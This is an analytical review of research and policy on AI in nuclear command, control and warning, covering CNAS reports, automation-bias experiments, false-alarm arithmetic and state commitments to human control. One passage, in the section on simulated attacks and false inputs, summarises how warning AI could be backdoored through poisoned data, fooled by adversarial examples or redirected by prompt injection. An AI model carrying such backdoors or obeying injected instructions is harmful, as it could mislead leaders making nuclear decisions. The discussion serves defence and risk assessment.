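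The historical record gives the proposal only limited support. Horowitz and Scharre describe the 1972 agreement as a perceived success. China and the United States signed agreements on air and sea encounters in 1998 and 2014, yet incidents between them continued. India and China's measures for their disputed border did not prevent fighting there in 2020, although an understanding about firearms probably limited the number of deaths. In the First World War, navies abandoned the old rules on attacking merchant ships because submarines could not follow them without surfacing and exposing themselves. Rules tend to last while both sides benefit from them. At least one Chinese officer, Senior Colonel Zhou Bo, saw a shared interest here. In February 2020 he proposed measures for military AI and cited the 1972 agreement as an example.

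Two of the measures in the CNAS report apply specifically to nuclear weapons. One is an agreement that humans will control every decision to launch, and the other is a ban on placing them aboard uncrewed submarines or aircraft that can return to base. Horowitz and Scharre argue that cheating on the first would do little harm, because most states would sign only if they already kept humans in control. If so, the agreement would also change few states' behaviour. Its main benefit would be to reassure rivals, but a rival that cannot inspect the software would have to take the promise on trust. Horowitz and Scharre offer all the report's measures as ideas for further study and endorse none of them.

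### Rivalry with China and the meaning of human control

CNAS next studied the subject by looking at America's two main rivals. In *U.S.-China Competition and Military AI* (2023), Jacob Stokes, Alexander Sullivan and Noah Greene identified five ways in which military AI could make war between the two countries more likely. It could give China a military edge through many separate improvements, and it could affect what leaders know and how they decide. The other three ways involve uncrewed systems, surveillance, and command and communications. They wrote about "strategic risks", in which they included both conventional war and the threat of nuclear war, and avoided the term "strategic stability" because people define it in competing ways.

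The report recommends slowing China's progress in AI for military and repressive uses and keeping American forces ahead. It also recommends negotiating confidence-building measures with China and making military AI a fundamental part of talks about nuclear weapons. These aims conflict, because a government that believes Washington is trying to hold it back has less reason to explain how its weapons work. The report proposes keeping the restrictions narrow to reduce this conflict, but Beijing might not see them as narrow. Samuel Bendett's companion report on Russia, *The Role of AI in Russia's Confrontation with the West*, followed in April 2024.

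By then the United States had promised, in the Pentagon's 2022 statement of nuclear policy, the Nuclear Posture Review, to keep a human in the loop for every step "critical to informing and executing" a presidential decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. Depp and Scharre (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability*, welcomed the promise and asked what it required in practice. An officer might, for instance, pass an algorithm's recommendation to the president without looking at the data behind it, in which case a human would be in the loop but would have contributed no judgement.

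This matters because of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output over one's own judgement or other evidence. Depp and Scharre also think it unrealistic to expect a person to watch a machine work correctly for hours and then notice at once when it fails. They suggest designing the human's job deliberately rather than leaving people with whatever the machine cannot do. They also ask whether the United States should extend its two-sensor rule for missile warning to AI by requiring two systems with different algorithms and training data. This would help only if the two systems failed in different ways, which designers would have to demonstrate.

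Depp and Scharre wanted the Pentagon to turn its officers' stated reluctance about nuclear-armed drones into official policy. To show how easily operators lose control of drones, they added the example of an Army drone that lost contact with its operators in southern Arizona in 2017 and flew more than 600 miles to Denver.

Scharre and Depp (2026) returned to the subject that June in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*. Asked whether nuclear AI was a priority for the Pentagon, they answered that it was "clearly taking a back seat". Some work continued, such as using AI to protect NC3 from cyberattack, but the department was concentrating on planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work. It had recently used AI to support intelligence analysis and planning for operations in Iran. This is reassuring about the launch system itself, but less so about Shanahan's worry, described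 earlier, that AI outside NC3 could shape a nuclear assessment without anyone noticing, since that could happen in intelligence analysis.

### Three areas and three risk factors

CNAS's main publication on the subject is *Averting AI Armageddon* (2025), by Jacob Stokes, Colin Kahl, Andrea Kendall-Taylor and Nicholas Lokker. It starts from China's nuclear build-up, which has turned a contest between two main powers into one between three, and the rapid improvement of AI over the same period. The authors present it as a synthesis for foreign policy and national security generalists. It organises other people's findings and doesn't offer new experiments or data.

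The report sorts the uses of AI that could affect nuclear risk into three areas:

- **NC3.** AI could help to warn of an attack, inform leaders or carry their orders.
- **The nuclear balance.** AI could change how well each side's forces would survive an attack, for instance by making them easier to find.
- **Entanglement.** This is the mixing of nuclear and conventional forces, sensors or networks, so that an attack on one threatens the other. AI in a conventional weapon could then create a nuclear danger.

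According to the report, the risk a particular use creates depends on the role of humans, how far the AI becomes a single point of failure (a part whose breakdown brings down the whole system), and the balance between offence and defence, meaning whether AI helps the attacker or the defender more.

In a hypothetical example, Arden builds a program that combines data from its satellites, radars and patrol drones. Arden wants it mainly for air defence in a conventional war, but the program also warns of missile launches and can spot Belmar's truck-mounted nuclear missiles. It therefore belongs to all three areas of the scheme. It is part of nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) because it informs Arden's leaders about a possible nuclear attack. It affects the nuclear balance because it threatens Belmar's second-strike capability. It is also entangled, because if Belmar attacks the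 program to weaken Arden's air defences, Arden may think Belmar is disabling its missile warning before a nuclear strike.

Arden could build the program in two ways. In the cheaper version, all the data passes through one piece of software, and the officer on duty sees only its conclusions. A bad update could make it report an attack that is not happening, and the officer would have no way to check. In the safer version, the officer also receives the radar and satellite data separately and can check the program's conclusions against them. The program is then no longer a single point of failure, and Arden is less likely to react to a false alarm.

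The safer version does not protect Belmar's missiles, however. Their survival depends on the third factor, which here is whether Arden's ability to find trucks improves faster than Belmar's ability to hide them. Belmar may even fear the safer version more, because a carefully built program is more likely to find Belmar's trucks. Having an officer check every warning in Arden's command centre would not remove that fear.

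Neither the report's summary nor the accompanying press release, CNAS's *The AI-Nuclear Nexus* (2025), ranks the areas by danger or weights the factors. Arden therefore cannot use the scheme to decide whether the safer version reduces the overall risk of nuclear war, since that version does better on two factors and possibly worse on the third. The factors also overlap. An officer is a useful check only if there is a second source to consult, so the role of humans depends partly on whether the AI is a single point of failure.

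Arden could partly measure these factors. It could count false alarms in exercises, record how often its officers overruled a wrong answer, and test how many trucks the program found among decoys. But there is no obvious way to convert a false alarm and a discovered truck into the same unit of risk, and Belmar would react to what it believed about the program, whatever the tests showed. The scheme works best as a checklist that keeps analysts from considering only the launch decision.

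The report ends with eight recommendations. It urges the United States to build expertise in the subject, include AI in reviews of the nuclear arsenal and in diplomacy about nuclear and other strategic risks, and promote norms for using it safely in nuclear forces. It also calls for consultation with allies that depend on American nuclear protection, and for crisis mechanisms with China and Russia, although the authors expect these to be difficult. Finally, it recommends investing in AI that protects satellites and computer networks, so that an enemy would gain less by attacking them, and setting criteria for "exactly how and when to keep humans in the loop", the gap Depp and Scharre had identified a year before.

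### Influence on research and policy

CNAS's work reached other specialists quickly. Field (2019) wrote about *A Stable Nuclear Future* for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in the month it appeared. The following March, Horowitz presented it to an academic network run by Strategic Command (Horowitz 2020, slides). SIPRI's short list of early studies also included one from CNAS. Horowitz (2026) cites both the 2019 paper and the 2025 report, but he co-wrote the first, so he is hardly an independent judge of it. These citations and invitations show that people knew the work, but they are weaker evidence that it changed anyone's mind.

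Some of the authors have also held government posts. Horowitz joined the Pentagon in 2022, the year after his report on confidence-building measures, and ran its policy office for emerging capabilities before returning to the University of Pennsylvania. Kahl was in government before he co-wrote his CNAS report. CNAS's *Averting AI Armageddon with Colin Kahl and Jacob Stokes* (2025), a podcast episode about the report, introduces him as a former undersecretary of defence for policy in the Biden administration. The Pentagon issued the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review while he held that post. When he co-wrote the report three years later, as a fellow at Stanford, he brought his government experience to the think tank, so some of CNAS's apparent influence on officials may run the other way.

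Official policy later resembled several of CNAS's suggestions. In a January 2021 report, Horowitz and Scharre discussed an agreement on human control of nuclear launches. The following year, the United States committed to human control in its Nuclear Posture Review and joined Britain and France in a statement on the need to maintain it. The 2021 report also discussed a code of conduct for military AI, and by November 2023 more than 40 countries had joined the United States in a declaration on its responsible use. Depp and Scharre then called for an agreement that included China, and Presidents Biden and Xi agreed on human control in November 2024. Scharre and Depp later described this agreement as a valuable first step that they had argued for.

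This sequence is consistent with CNAS having influenced policy, but a simpler explanation for much of it is that American officers were already saying that humans should control nuclear weapons. Horowitz and Scharre themselves quoted Jack Shanahan, who had rejected automated retaliation outright in 2019, when he was head of the Pentagon's AI centre. Other bodies were also working on related questions. At a March 2021 event recorded by CNAS (2021), Scharre noted that the National Security Commission on AI had just devoted a chapter of its report to the risks of autonomous and AI-enabled weapons. CNAS may have helped to put a common view into words that officials could use, but showing that it caused a decision would require drafts or accounts from the people who made the decision.

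A better test is what happened to CNAS's more distinctive ideas. None of the statements above sets rules for encounters between autonomous ships or aircraft, as the proposed incidents agreement would. In January 2024, three years after CNAS had raised the subject, Depp and Scharre were still asking for an official policy against nuclear-armed drones. Proposals that would have required something new made much less progress than those that matched existing practice.

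### Funding and the place of nuclear research

Both private donors and the Pentagon have paid for this work. The Carnegie Corporation of New York supported the 2019 paper and the 2021 report. The 2019 paper also received money from the Air Force Office of Scientific Research and the Minerva Research Initiative, which funds social science for the Pentagon. In his presentation to Strategic Command, Horowitz credited Minerva with providing funding and access to important people.

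Critics of think tanks argue that donors can influence research without dictating conclusions. Donors can choose which projects to fund, and researchers who hope for another grant may avoid recommendations that would offend the funder. CNAS (2025) addresses some of these concerns in a statement printed in its reports. CNAS says it takes no institutional positions, so the authors alone are responsible for what they write. It also says it does not lobby, uses foreign money only for genuine research, and names all its donors on its website every year.

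Disclosure of funding lets readers look for conflicts of interest, but it cannot show which studies were never done because nobody funded them. A sceptic might notice that the CNAS papers generally treat the United States as the cautious power and Russia or China as the reckless one. Pentagon money could encourage that view, but so could the evidence, since the Soviet Union did develop Perimeter and Russia is developing Poseidon. The papers also discuss American failures at length, including lost drones and the Patriot shootdowns of 2003, which makes bias alone a less convincing explanation.

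CNAS's current work on AI risk is mostly in its AI Security and Stability project, which draws on four of its programmes. Coefficient Giving, a grant-maker called Open Philanthropy until late 2025, funds the project. The AI Frontiers commentary discussed earlier, which complained that grants follow dramatic stories about machines launching missiles, listed the funder under its old name. The project doesn't fit that complaint well, because nuclear weapons are a small part of it. CNAS's web page for the project, *Artificial Intelligence Security and Stability*, lists five lines of work. Nuclear stability appears in the first, in a list of dangers that also includes cyberattacks, biological weapons and harm to the financial system. Computing power and Chinese decision-making each have their own line.

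Of the 34 items on the page's reading list, two have "nuclear" in the title: Depp and Scharre's 2024 article and a commentary called *AI Nuclear Weapons Catastrophe Can Be Avoided*. Four titles refer to chips or computing power, and another four mention China. Other items cover chip smuggling, Chinese companies' copying of American models, and who will make money from AI. CNAS (2025), an April report on competition with China, mentions nuclear systems in passing, along with biosecurity and cybersecurity, as areas where AI could create new weaknesses.

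Titles are a crude measure, and this list understates CNAS's nuclear work because it omits *Averting AI Armageddon*, whose authors came from the regional programmes and Stanford. The first item on the list is *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), on artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could match people at most intellectual tasks. The CNAS page introduces the report by describing AI's steady progress and the forecasts it has encouraged. It does not mention nuclear weapons, though a reader might expect a report with that title to cover how such a system would affect nuclear deterrence.

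## AI in early warning and advice to leaders

CNAS lists nuclear command, control, and communications (NC3) first among the areas where AI could affect nuclear risk. Researchers argue most about three NC3 functions: strategic warning, decision support, and adaptive targeting, which means revising nuclear strike plans during a war. In each, a faulty program could mislead the people who decide whether to retaliate, even if it could not launch weapons itself.

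### What the software would do

Early-warning software assesses whether a flash of heat or a radar echo comes from a missile. Computers have done part of this work for decades. *On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026) describes American radars designed in the 1950s that filtered cluttered signals automatically, and 1970s satellites that identified missile exhaust by its infrared signature. Machine learning could improve the filtering and reduce false alarms from space debris and reflected sunlight. It could also merge data from many sensors, as the Pathfinder program already does.

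Decision-support software would work more like a fast wargame. It could model how a crisis might escalate, estimate how the adversary would respond to each move, and point out options the staff had missed. *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons* (Peters, 2026), a commentary for the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, urges the Pentagon to use language models to understand escalation. In September 2025, Shanahan wrote that such models were still too brittle and opaque for intelligence analysis that informs nuclear decisions. He wanted officials to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear planning.

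Adaptive targeting matters most after the first nuclear strikes. If Arden has lost half its missiles, its planners need to know which forces remain, which targets in Belmar are still standing, and which forces to assign to each target. Hays thinks AI could speed this up by merging satellite, radar and signals intelligence into an estimate of what has survived. Software could also help long before a war, for instance by finding the best flight path for a cruise missile.

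Public evidence of actual use is limited. Lin (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, wrote that the public did not know how any particular country used AI for any particular purpose in nuclear command and control. Participants at a Federation of American Scientists roundtable in February 2026 assumed that AI was already part of some NC3 components. The Federation's policy memo *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration* reports that simpler forms of AI already work in areas such as early-warning sensors, and that decision support may follow. Hays adds that the United States has made no explicit policy decision to put AI into the critical decision points of NC3.

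These accounts are compatible if AI already helps process sensor data but does not yet advise on whether or how to strike. Mishra and Reiner see official language moving towards a larger role for AI. The 2018 Nuclear Posture Review promised new technology for displaying and analysing information but did not mention AI. In 2025 Strategic Command told Congress it would use AI to "enable and accelerate human decision-making".

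The clearest public example of AI in wartime targeting comes from conventional war. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) describes the Maven Smart System, which helps American forces identify targets. US Central Command reportedly used it extensively in the war against Iran, and senior commanders received information in minutes that used to take hours or days. Before that, an army corps using Maven with 20 people had performed about as well as a targeting cell that needed more than 2,000 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Nuclear planners might want to save time and staff in the same way, but they could not correct a mistake by revising the next day's target list.

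### The 1983 false alarm and what an alarm is worth

Critics of AI in these roles make four claims. No data from real nuclear attacks exist, so the software must learn from simulations. An enemy can feed it false inputs or corrupt its training data. Operators tend to defer to machines. Leaders have only minutes to catch any error the operators miss. If these claims are true, AI could cause a mistaken nuclear launch even where a person gives the order. Supporters reply that faster detection gives leaders more time, that people make mistakes too, and that militaries test such systems thoroughly.

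Both sides can find support in the Soviet false alarm of September 1983. The satellite warning system, Oko, reported incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the watch officer, correctly told his superiors that the system had malfunctioned. He later said he doubted the warning partly because Oko showed only five missiles, and he expected a real first strike to be far larger. The usual explanation for the error is that the satellites mistook sunlight reflected from clouds for missile exhaust.

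The Petrov case is good evidence that a warning system can be badly wrong, and that an officer can catch the error using knowledge that is not built into the system. It does not show that AI would do worse, because Oko did not use machine learning. A program that had learned to tell sunlight from missile exhaust might never have raised the alarm. The case also does not show that war would have followed if Petrov had passed the warning on, because his superiors would still have had to believe it and decide to act.

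The rarity of attacks also supported Petrov's doubts. A warning system can give a false positive, which is an alarm without an attack, or a false negative, which is an attack without an alarm. Suppose that the chance of an attack on Arden is one in a million on any given day. Arden's system detects 99% of attacks, and it gives a false alarm on one day in 10,000, or about once every 27 years. Over 100 million days, Arden could expect 100 attacks, of which the system would detect 99, and about 10,000 false alarms. An alarm would therefore mean only about a 1% chance of attack.

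Suppose Arden adds another sensor with the same error rates and treats an attack as confirmed only when both sensors report it. If the sensors are fully independent, the new one will confirm 98 of the 99 real alarms and only one of the 10,000 false ones, so an attack reported by both has about a 99% chance of being real. But if everything that causes a false alarm in one sensor also causes one in the other, the new sensor will confirm all 10,000 false alarms and provide no benefit.

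| Arden's warning system | Real attacks reported | False alarms | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 99 | 10,000 | 1% |
| Two fully independent sensors | 98 | 1 | 99% |
| Two sensors that share 1 in 100 false alarms | 98 | 101 | 49% |
| Two sensors that share every false alarm | 98 | 10,000 | 1% |

If a shared fault causes even one in 100 of the false alarms to affect both sensors, confidence falls from 99% to about half. AI could introduce such a fault. Radar and satellites normally provide a check on each other, but if a single program interprets the data from both, an error in that program can produce two matching false reports. Depp and Scharre suggest using two systems with different algorithms and training data to prevent this.

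The example also suggests that reducing false alarms would make alarms more reliable than improving detection would. Raising the detection rate from 99% to 99.9% would leave the chance that a single sensor's alarm signals a real attack at about 1%, while cutting false alarms by 90% would raise it to about 9%. Requiring two sensors to agree would also make Arden miss two attacks in 100 instead of one, which a state that fears a disarming first strike may not accept.

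The result depends on the assumed chance of attack, which nobody knows. If Arden's leaders thought during a severe crisis that the chance was one in 1,000 per day, the same alarm from the same single sensor would mean a 91% chance of attack. A false alarm is therefore most convincing during a crisis, when it is also most dangerous. Petrov's false alarm came at a very tense point in the Cold War, less than a month after a Soviet fighter shot down a South Korean airliner.

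### Simulated attacks and false inputs

In November 1979 someone caused a false alarm by loading a training tape into an operational American warning computer. Lin argues that an AI responsible for combining all the warning data would almost certainly have taken the exercise for a real attack. A realistic training tape contains the same data that a real attack would produce, so somebody had to look beyond the data to see that the alarm was false. A system trained on simulations might be especially easy to fool, because it would have learned to recognise simulated attacks. Much would depend on where the system got its data, however, since a program connected directly to the radars, rather than to the computer with the tape, would have detected no missiles.

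The lack of real data is a serious problem for advice and wartime targeting, because there is no record of how often leaders back down after a limited nuclear strike. It is somewhat less serious for warning, because satellites regularly observe real missile tests and space launches. But they have never observed a mass attack, with the jamming, decoys and damaged sensors that might come with it.

Michael Horowitz gives the main reply in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, arguing that militaries want their systems to work and test them strictly. The American military has been slow to put AI into critical systems partly because it is hard to prove that such systems are safe. If Horowitz is right, a warning program trained on poor data would probably fail its tests or never reach testing.

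This is a good reason to expect caution, but testing can't easily establish that a very rare error is rare enough. To be 95% confident that false alarms occur on no more than one day in 10,000, Arden would have to run its system for about 30,000 days, or 82 years, without a false alarm. Engineers could simulate those days much faster, but the result would be only as reliable as the simulations. Older rule-based systems have the same problem, although their designers can at least read the rules and look for mistakes.

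Deliberate deception is harder to test for, since the enemy chooses the method. The Federation of American Scientists' memo describes several methods. Poisoned training data or tampered code could give a model a hidden backdoor. After deployment, an attacker could use adversarial examples, which are inputs altered so that the model misreads them, or prompt injection, which hides instructions in text that a language model will process. Large models are so opaque that such attacks may go unnoticed. Shanahan adds that an enemy could leave the software alone and corrupt the information around it, for example with a fabricated recording of a leader's statement.

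Conventional computers are vulnerable to hackers too, so a fair assessment compares AI with the system it would replace. Horowitz acknowledges, however, that an ordinary program may work well until someone hacks it, whereas an AI algorithm may also fail because of inadequate training data.

Belmar would rarely want Arden to believe that a nuclear attack was under way, because Arden might retaliate. A third party that wanted the two states to fight would be more likely to fake an attack. If Belmar were planning a first strike, it would want Arden's system to miss it. Testing only for false alarms would therefore miss the deception that a nuclear rival has most reason to attempt.

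### Automation bias

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three people. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) describes a cascade of human and machine failures that began with an error in the automated decision aid and worsened because relying on automated settings was established practice.

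The Patriot case shows that trained soldiers can act on a machine's mistake with fatal results. It is weaker evidence about nuclear war, because a Patriot crew can fire within moments on its own authority, whereas an American nuclear launch requires a decision by the president. It is also unclear whether the crews trusted the machine too much or followed their instructions. Kahn and colleagues point out that if procedures require operators to accept an algorithm's output, the fault lies with the organisation that wrote them. The shootdowns also don't show that the crews would have done better without automation. According to Kahn and colleagues, when the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew had rejected its output.

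Experiments can isolate the effect of a machine's advice. In the late 1990s the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested 80 students on a simple flight simulator. Skitka describes the design in *Automation*, a report to NASA. The students kept a moving target centred with a joystick, pressed buttons as they passed points on a map, and watched a set of gauges. Half of them also had an automated aid that told them when to act. The researchers warned this group that the aid could be wrong but that the other instruments were always right. Out of 100 events, the aid gave no instruction in six that needed a response and the wrong instruction in another six.

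Students with the aid missed 41% of the events it failed to flag, while students without it missed only 3% of the same events. Psychologists call such failures errors of omission. The aided students also made errors of commission, following 65% of the aid's wrong instructions although the instruments in front of them showed the right answer. They made both kinds of error even though they underestimated the aid's reliability, believing on average that it alerted them to 81% of events when the true figure was 94%.

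Supporters of automation can cite the same experiment, in which students with the aid responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events and those without it to about 84. That improvement would justify using the aid in many jobs, but in nuclear warning one wrong response to a false alarm could outweigh any number of routine successes.

Professional pilots made similar mistakes. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which the cockpit display showed a false message that an engine was on fire. The pilots knew of five other signs of fire they could check, but almost all of them shut down the engine. Afterwards they said the message alone would not justify a shutdown. Mosier, Skitka and Heers found that pilots who felt accountable for their performance checked more and made fewer errors, but the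 researchers' own attempt to make pilots accountable had no significant effect. Some pilots also "remembered" confirming signs that had never appeared. A warning officer might likewise tell a commander in good faith that another source had confirmed an attack when none had.

Adding people may not help much either. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that two-person crews were as likely as people working alone to make either kind of error. Two officers who watch the same screen are like the two sensors with a shared fault in the earlier example. Training about automation bias reduced errors of commission but not errors of omission. This suggests that training may help with false alarms, but less with attacks that the machine fails to report.

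Horowitz and Kahn studied a military task on a much larger scale, with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had seven or ten seconds to judge whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from a picture that hid some of its features. They then saw an adviser's opinion, which was right or wrong at random, and could change their answer. The researchers described the adviser as either a human analyst or an AI algorithm, and as either extensively tested or still in testing. When the adviser was an AI, people with the least knowledge and experience of AI had a 20% chance of switching. The chance peaked at 25% among people with a moderate background and fell to 16% among those with the most.

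Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge of AI makes people overconfident in it. But changing an answer to follow advice is not always a mistake, since about half the advice was correct. Participants also correctly identified an average of only 2.65 of five aircraft in the practice rounds, compared with the 2.5 expected from guessing. People that unsure of their own answers have good reason to listen to an adviser. The experiment is better evidence of how much people rely on AI than of how often they rely on it wrongly.

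Kahn and colleagues directly measured how often people follow wrong advice from an AI. In May 2025 they gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the American military academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. They used only the easier rounds, in which participants could check the answer themselves. Cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9% of their rounds with an AI adviser, and the public did so in 9.0%. The researchers estimated that when the AI was wrong, cadets followed it 8% of the time and the public 18%, after adjusting for differences such as practice scores. Cadets also switched their answers nearly twice as often when told that the adviser was well tested, but this made little difference to the public.

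Kahn and colleagues think the cadets' training may explain the difference but acknowledge that they cannot prove it. The cadets took the test three years after the public, when AI was more familiar, and they were better at the task from the start, answering 77% correctly during practice, compared with 52% for the public. The apparent rate at which both groups rejected correct advice, about 45% of rounds, probably overstates their distrust. The number of rounds used to calculate it matches the number of all easier rounds with AI advice, so the rate seems to include people who had already given the right answer and had no reason to switch.

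None of these experiments reproduced the long, uneventful watches that nuclear warning officers keep. This matters because, as Kahn and colleagues note, earlier research found more automation bias with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. An officer whose system gives a false alarm once in 27 years will have almost no practice in doubting it, so making the system more accurate could weaken the human check on its remaining errors.

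### Minutes to decide

Faster detection is the most direct way to give leaders more time. Horowitz suggests that the extra minutes could let a leader decide more carefully instead of making a snap judgement, which would reduce the pressure to strike first.

The gain has a physical limit, however, because software cannot make a warhead rise above a radar's horizon any sooner. AI might warn the president of a possible attack earlier without confirming it earlier. Officials who acted on the early warning alone would lose the check provided by the other sensor, which in Arden's case made the difference between a 1% and a 99% chance that the attack was real. Hays warns that faster automated processing could bypass the sensors needed for confirmation, and recommends putting resilience and redundancy ahead of speed.

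Time saved by AI is useful only if leaders use it to deliberate. One panellist at the Federation of American Scientists' roundtable argued that delay can calm a crisis, because diplomacy through human channels gives both sides time for restraint. Strategic Command's aim to "accelerate" decisions leaves unclear whether the time gained would go to more thought or to a quicker response. Shanahan also fears that a small error could spread through several connected AI systems. In a crisis, there may be no time to work out how AI shaped the intelligence behind a recommendation.

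The danger also depends on the weapons. Lin gives the example of silo missiles, which a state may feel it must launch on warning. Better software might reduce the number of false alarms, but each one would be much less dangerous if Arden gave up its silo missiles and relied on submarines that Belmar could not find, because Arden could then wait to see whether any warheads landed.

### Deciding which uses are acceptable

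Lin tries to move the debate away from whether AI in general is good or bad for nuclear safety. He considers it absurd to let a computer decide to launch, while nobody objects to auto-complete in a report about nuclear forces. He offers five principles for the uses in between. People should keep meaningful control, and analysts should judge AI together with a state's forces and doctrine. States should not count on international limits that nobody can verify, but they can restrain their own riskier uses. They can also use AI to strengthen human control, for example by flagging possible problems in the continuous vetting of people with access to nuclear weapons.

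To help states decide which uses are riskier, Lin lists six conditions. A use is safer if:

- mistakes would have minor consequences
- companies already pursue something similar
- people have time to review the output
- they can check it against a known right answer
- the rest of the system can keep working if the AI fails
- an independent safeguard can limit the damage.

Predictive maintenance does well on this list. People have time to review targets chosen in advance, but not targets chosen during an attack. Engineers can check whether a flight path is efficient. A recommended course of action is harder to check because it often depends on guessing what an enemy intends, and there may be no right answer to compare it with. Attack warning does badly on consequences and time, but it could still meet the condition about keeping the rest of the system working if officers can read the original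 sensor data without the AI.

Lin says the conditions have no common unit, but also that a use makes more sense the more of them it meets. That comes close to counting them, which could mislead. A warning program that meets four conditions might still be far more dangerous than a maintenance program that meets three, because the possible harm is much greater. The conditions also describe only risk, so an application could meet all six and not be worth building. The list is more useful for finding problems with a proposal than for ranking proposals.

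The Federation of American Scientists' memo proposes a standard risk assessment for officials to carry out before adding AI to NC3 or to the maintenance of nuclear warheads. Strategic Command would write it with the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, two Pentagon policy offices and the agency responsible for American warheads, then apply it with the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office. Evaluators would use realistic data, which might have to be secret, to measure confabulation, in which a generative model confidently produces false content. They would also watch how operators use the system when they are tired, distracted or under pressure, and have a team attack the system as an enemy might.

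Testing operators and software together is the most valuable part of this plan, because the experiments on automation bias suggest that a program can pass tests on its own and still lead its users into error. Testing for confabulation suits language models that advise or summarise, but it is less relevant to programs that classify radar echoes. For warning systems, the false alarm rate and faults shared by sensors matter more. The memo does not specify what error rate should disqualify a system, or who could refuse to field one. It recommends that DARPA and the Chief Digital and AI Office join the Nuclear Weapons Council, which oversees the American arsenal. This would involve people who understand AI in the council's decisions, but would not by itself give them a veto.

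## Human control of launch and automated retaliation

A program that misleads a president is dangerous even if the president still makes the decision, but governments have mostly addressed the simpler danger that a machine might decide instead. Several nuclear-armed states have promised to keep humans in control of their nuclear weapons, though their promises differ in scope. A few strategists, however, have argued that a machine able to retaliate on its own could deter an attack better than a leader who might die or hesitate.

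### In the loop, on the loop and meaningful control

A human in the loop must approve an action, whereas a human on the loop supervises a system that acts by itself unless stopped. The difference matters most when the person does nothing. If the officer overseeing Belmar's missiles is dead or cut off, the missiles stay in their silos when launch requires the officer's approval but launch when the officer has only a veto.

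Meaningful human control is a looser standard that diplomats discuss in talks on autonomous conventional weapons. It concerns whether a person can really influence what happens, and states have not agreed on a definition. *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025), a SIPRI report, says that states in those talks thought an operator should know enough about the weapon and the situation to exercise judgement. They also thought the operator should be able to limit the weapon's targets, area and duration of use, change its mission, and switch it off. Russia objects to the word "meaningful" and to any discussion of degrees of human involvement.

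A human can be in the loop without having meaningful control. In one hypothetical case, a program offers Belmar's president a single option, a strike on 40 targets in Arden, and the president approves it. A human is in the loop because the strike requires the president's approval. Meaningful control also depends on whether the president can see the evidence, ask for a smaller strike or wait. Human advisers might also present only one plan, but the president could ask them what they had rejected and why.

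In another case, a program prepares a launch and an officer on the loop has two minutes to veto it. If comparing the radar data with the satellite data takes three minutes, the officer can only guess. Ten minutes would give the officer much more meaningful control, although the officer would still be on the loop.

Finally, a president might order a launch and a computer might then transmit the order to the crews without human involvement, as the American message system already does. This removes little human judgement, since the president has already decided and the crews must still act on the order, but it does remove people who might have noticed something wrong with the order.

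If the only test is whether a human is in the loop, the president with one option would therefore pass and the automatic transmission would be in doubt, although the president's case is probably more dangerous. The Pentagon avoids the phrase "in the loop" for conventional weapons and instead requires "appropriate levels of human judgment", partly because the phrase suggests that somebody controls a weapon all the way to its target, which is rarely possible. It keeps the phrase for nuclear weapons, where it sets a higher standard.

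### What states have promised

The main commitments date from 2022 or later.

| Date | Who made it | What humans are to control |
|---|---|---|
| July 2022 | France, Britain and the United States, in a joint paper for a conference on the Non-Proliferation Treaty | All actions critical to informing and carrying out decisions on nuclear use |
| October 2022 | The United States, in its Nuclear Posture Review | All actions critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons |
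| September 2024 | France, Pakistan, Britain, the United States and others, in a "Blueprint for Action" on military AI | Nuclear decision-making |
| November 2024 | Presidents Biden and Xi | The decision to use nuclear weapons |
| Fiscal year 2025 | The US Congress, in section 1638 of the annual defence authorization act | Nuclear decisions |

The wording determines which uses of AI a promise covers. Suppose a program warns Arden's leaders that Belmar has attacked, and they order a launch without any officer checking the warning. This would be consistent with the Biden–Xi statement, because humans made the decision, but it would break the promise in the Nuclear Posture Review, because no human was in the loop for the warning, which was critical to informing that decision.

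AI Frontiers describes Section 1638, part of an act of Congress, only as calling for a human in the loop. In 2023, members of Congress had introduced a more specific bill that would have barred using government money to launch a nuclear weapon with an autonomous system.

As of October 2025, Su and colleagues found no clear official position on AI and nuclear weapons from Russia, India, Israel or North Korea. The other five nuclear-armed states have made some kind of commitment, though Pakistan's is based on its support for the 2024 Blueprint. In December 2024, however, the commander of Russia's missile forces, Sergei Karakaev, said that replacing humans in the decision to use nuclear weapons was "currently impractical" because the military had not yet fully studied the technology. He could revise that judgement as the technology improves.

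#### The United Nations vote

*Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (resolution 80/23), which the UN General Assembly adopted on 1 December 2025, went further than any of these promises. The Assembly demands human "control and oversight" of NC3 systems as a whole until states have eliminated nuclear weapons. It also urges nuclear-armed states to publish policies stating that these systems will not initiate a decision to use nuclear weapons on their own, and explaining how the states will ensure this.

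The resolution passed by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. According to the United Nations, the nine opponents were Argentina, Burundi, the Central African Republic, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, Britain and the United States. China, India and Pakistan abstained, so no nuclear-armed state voted in favour. Three of the opponents had signed the 2022 joint paper, which the resolution quotes.

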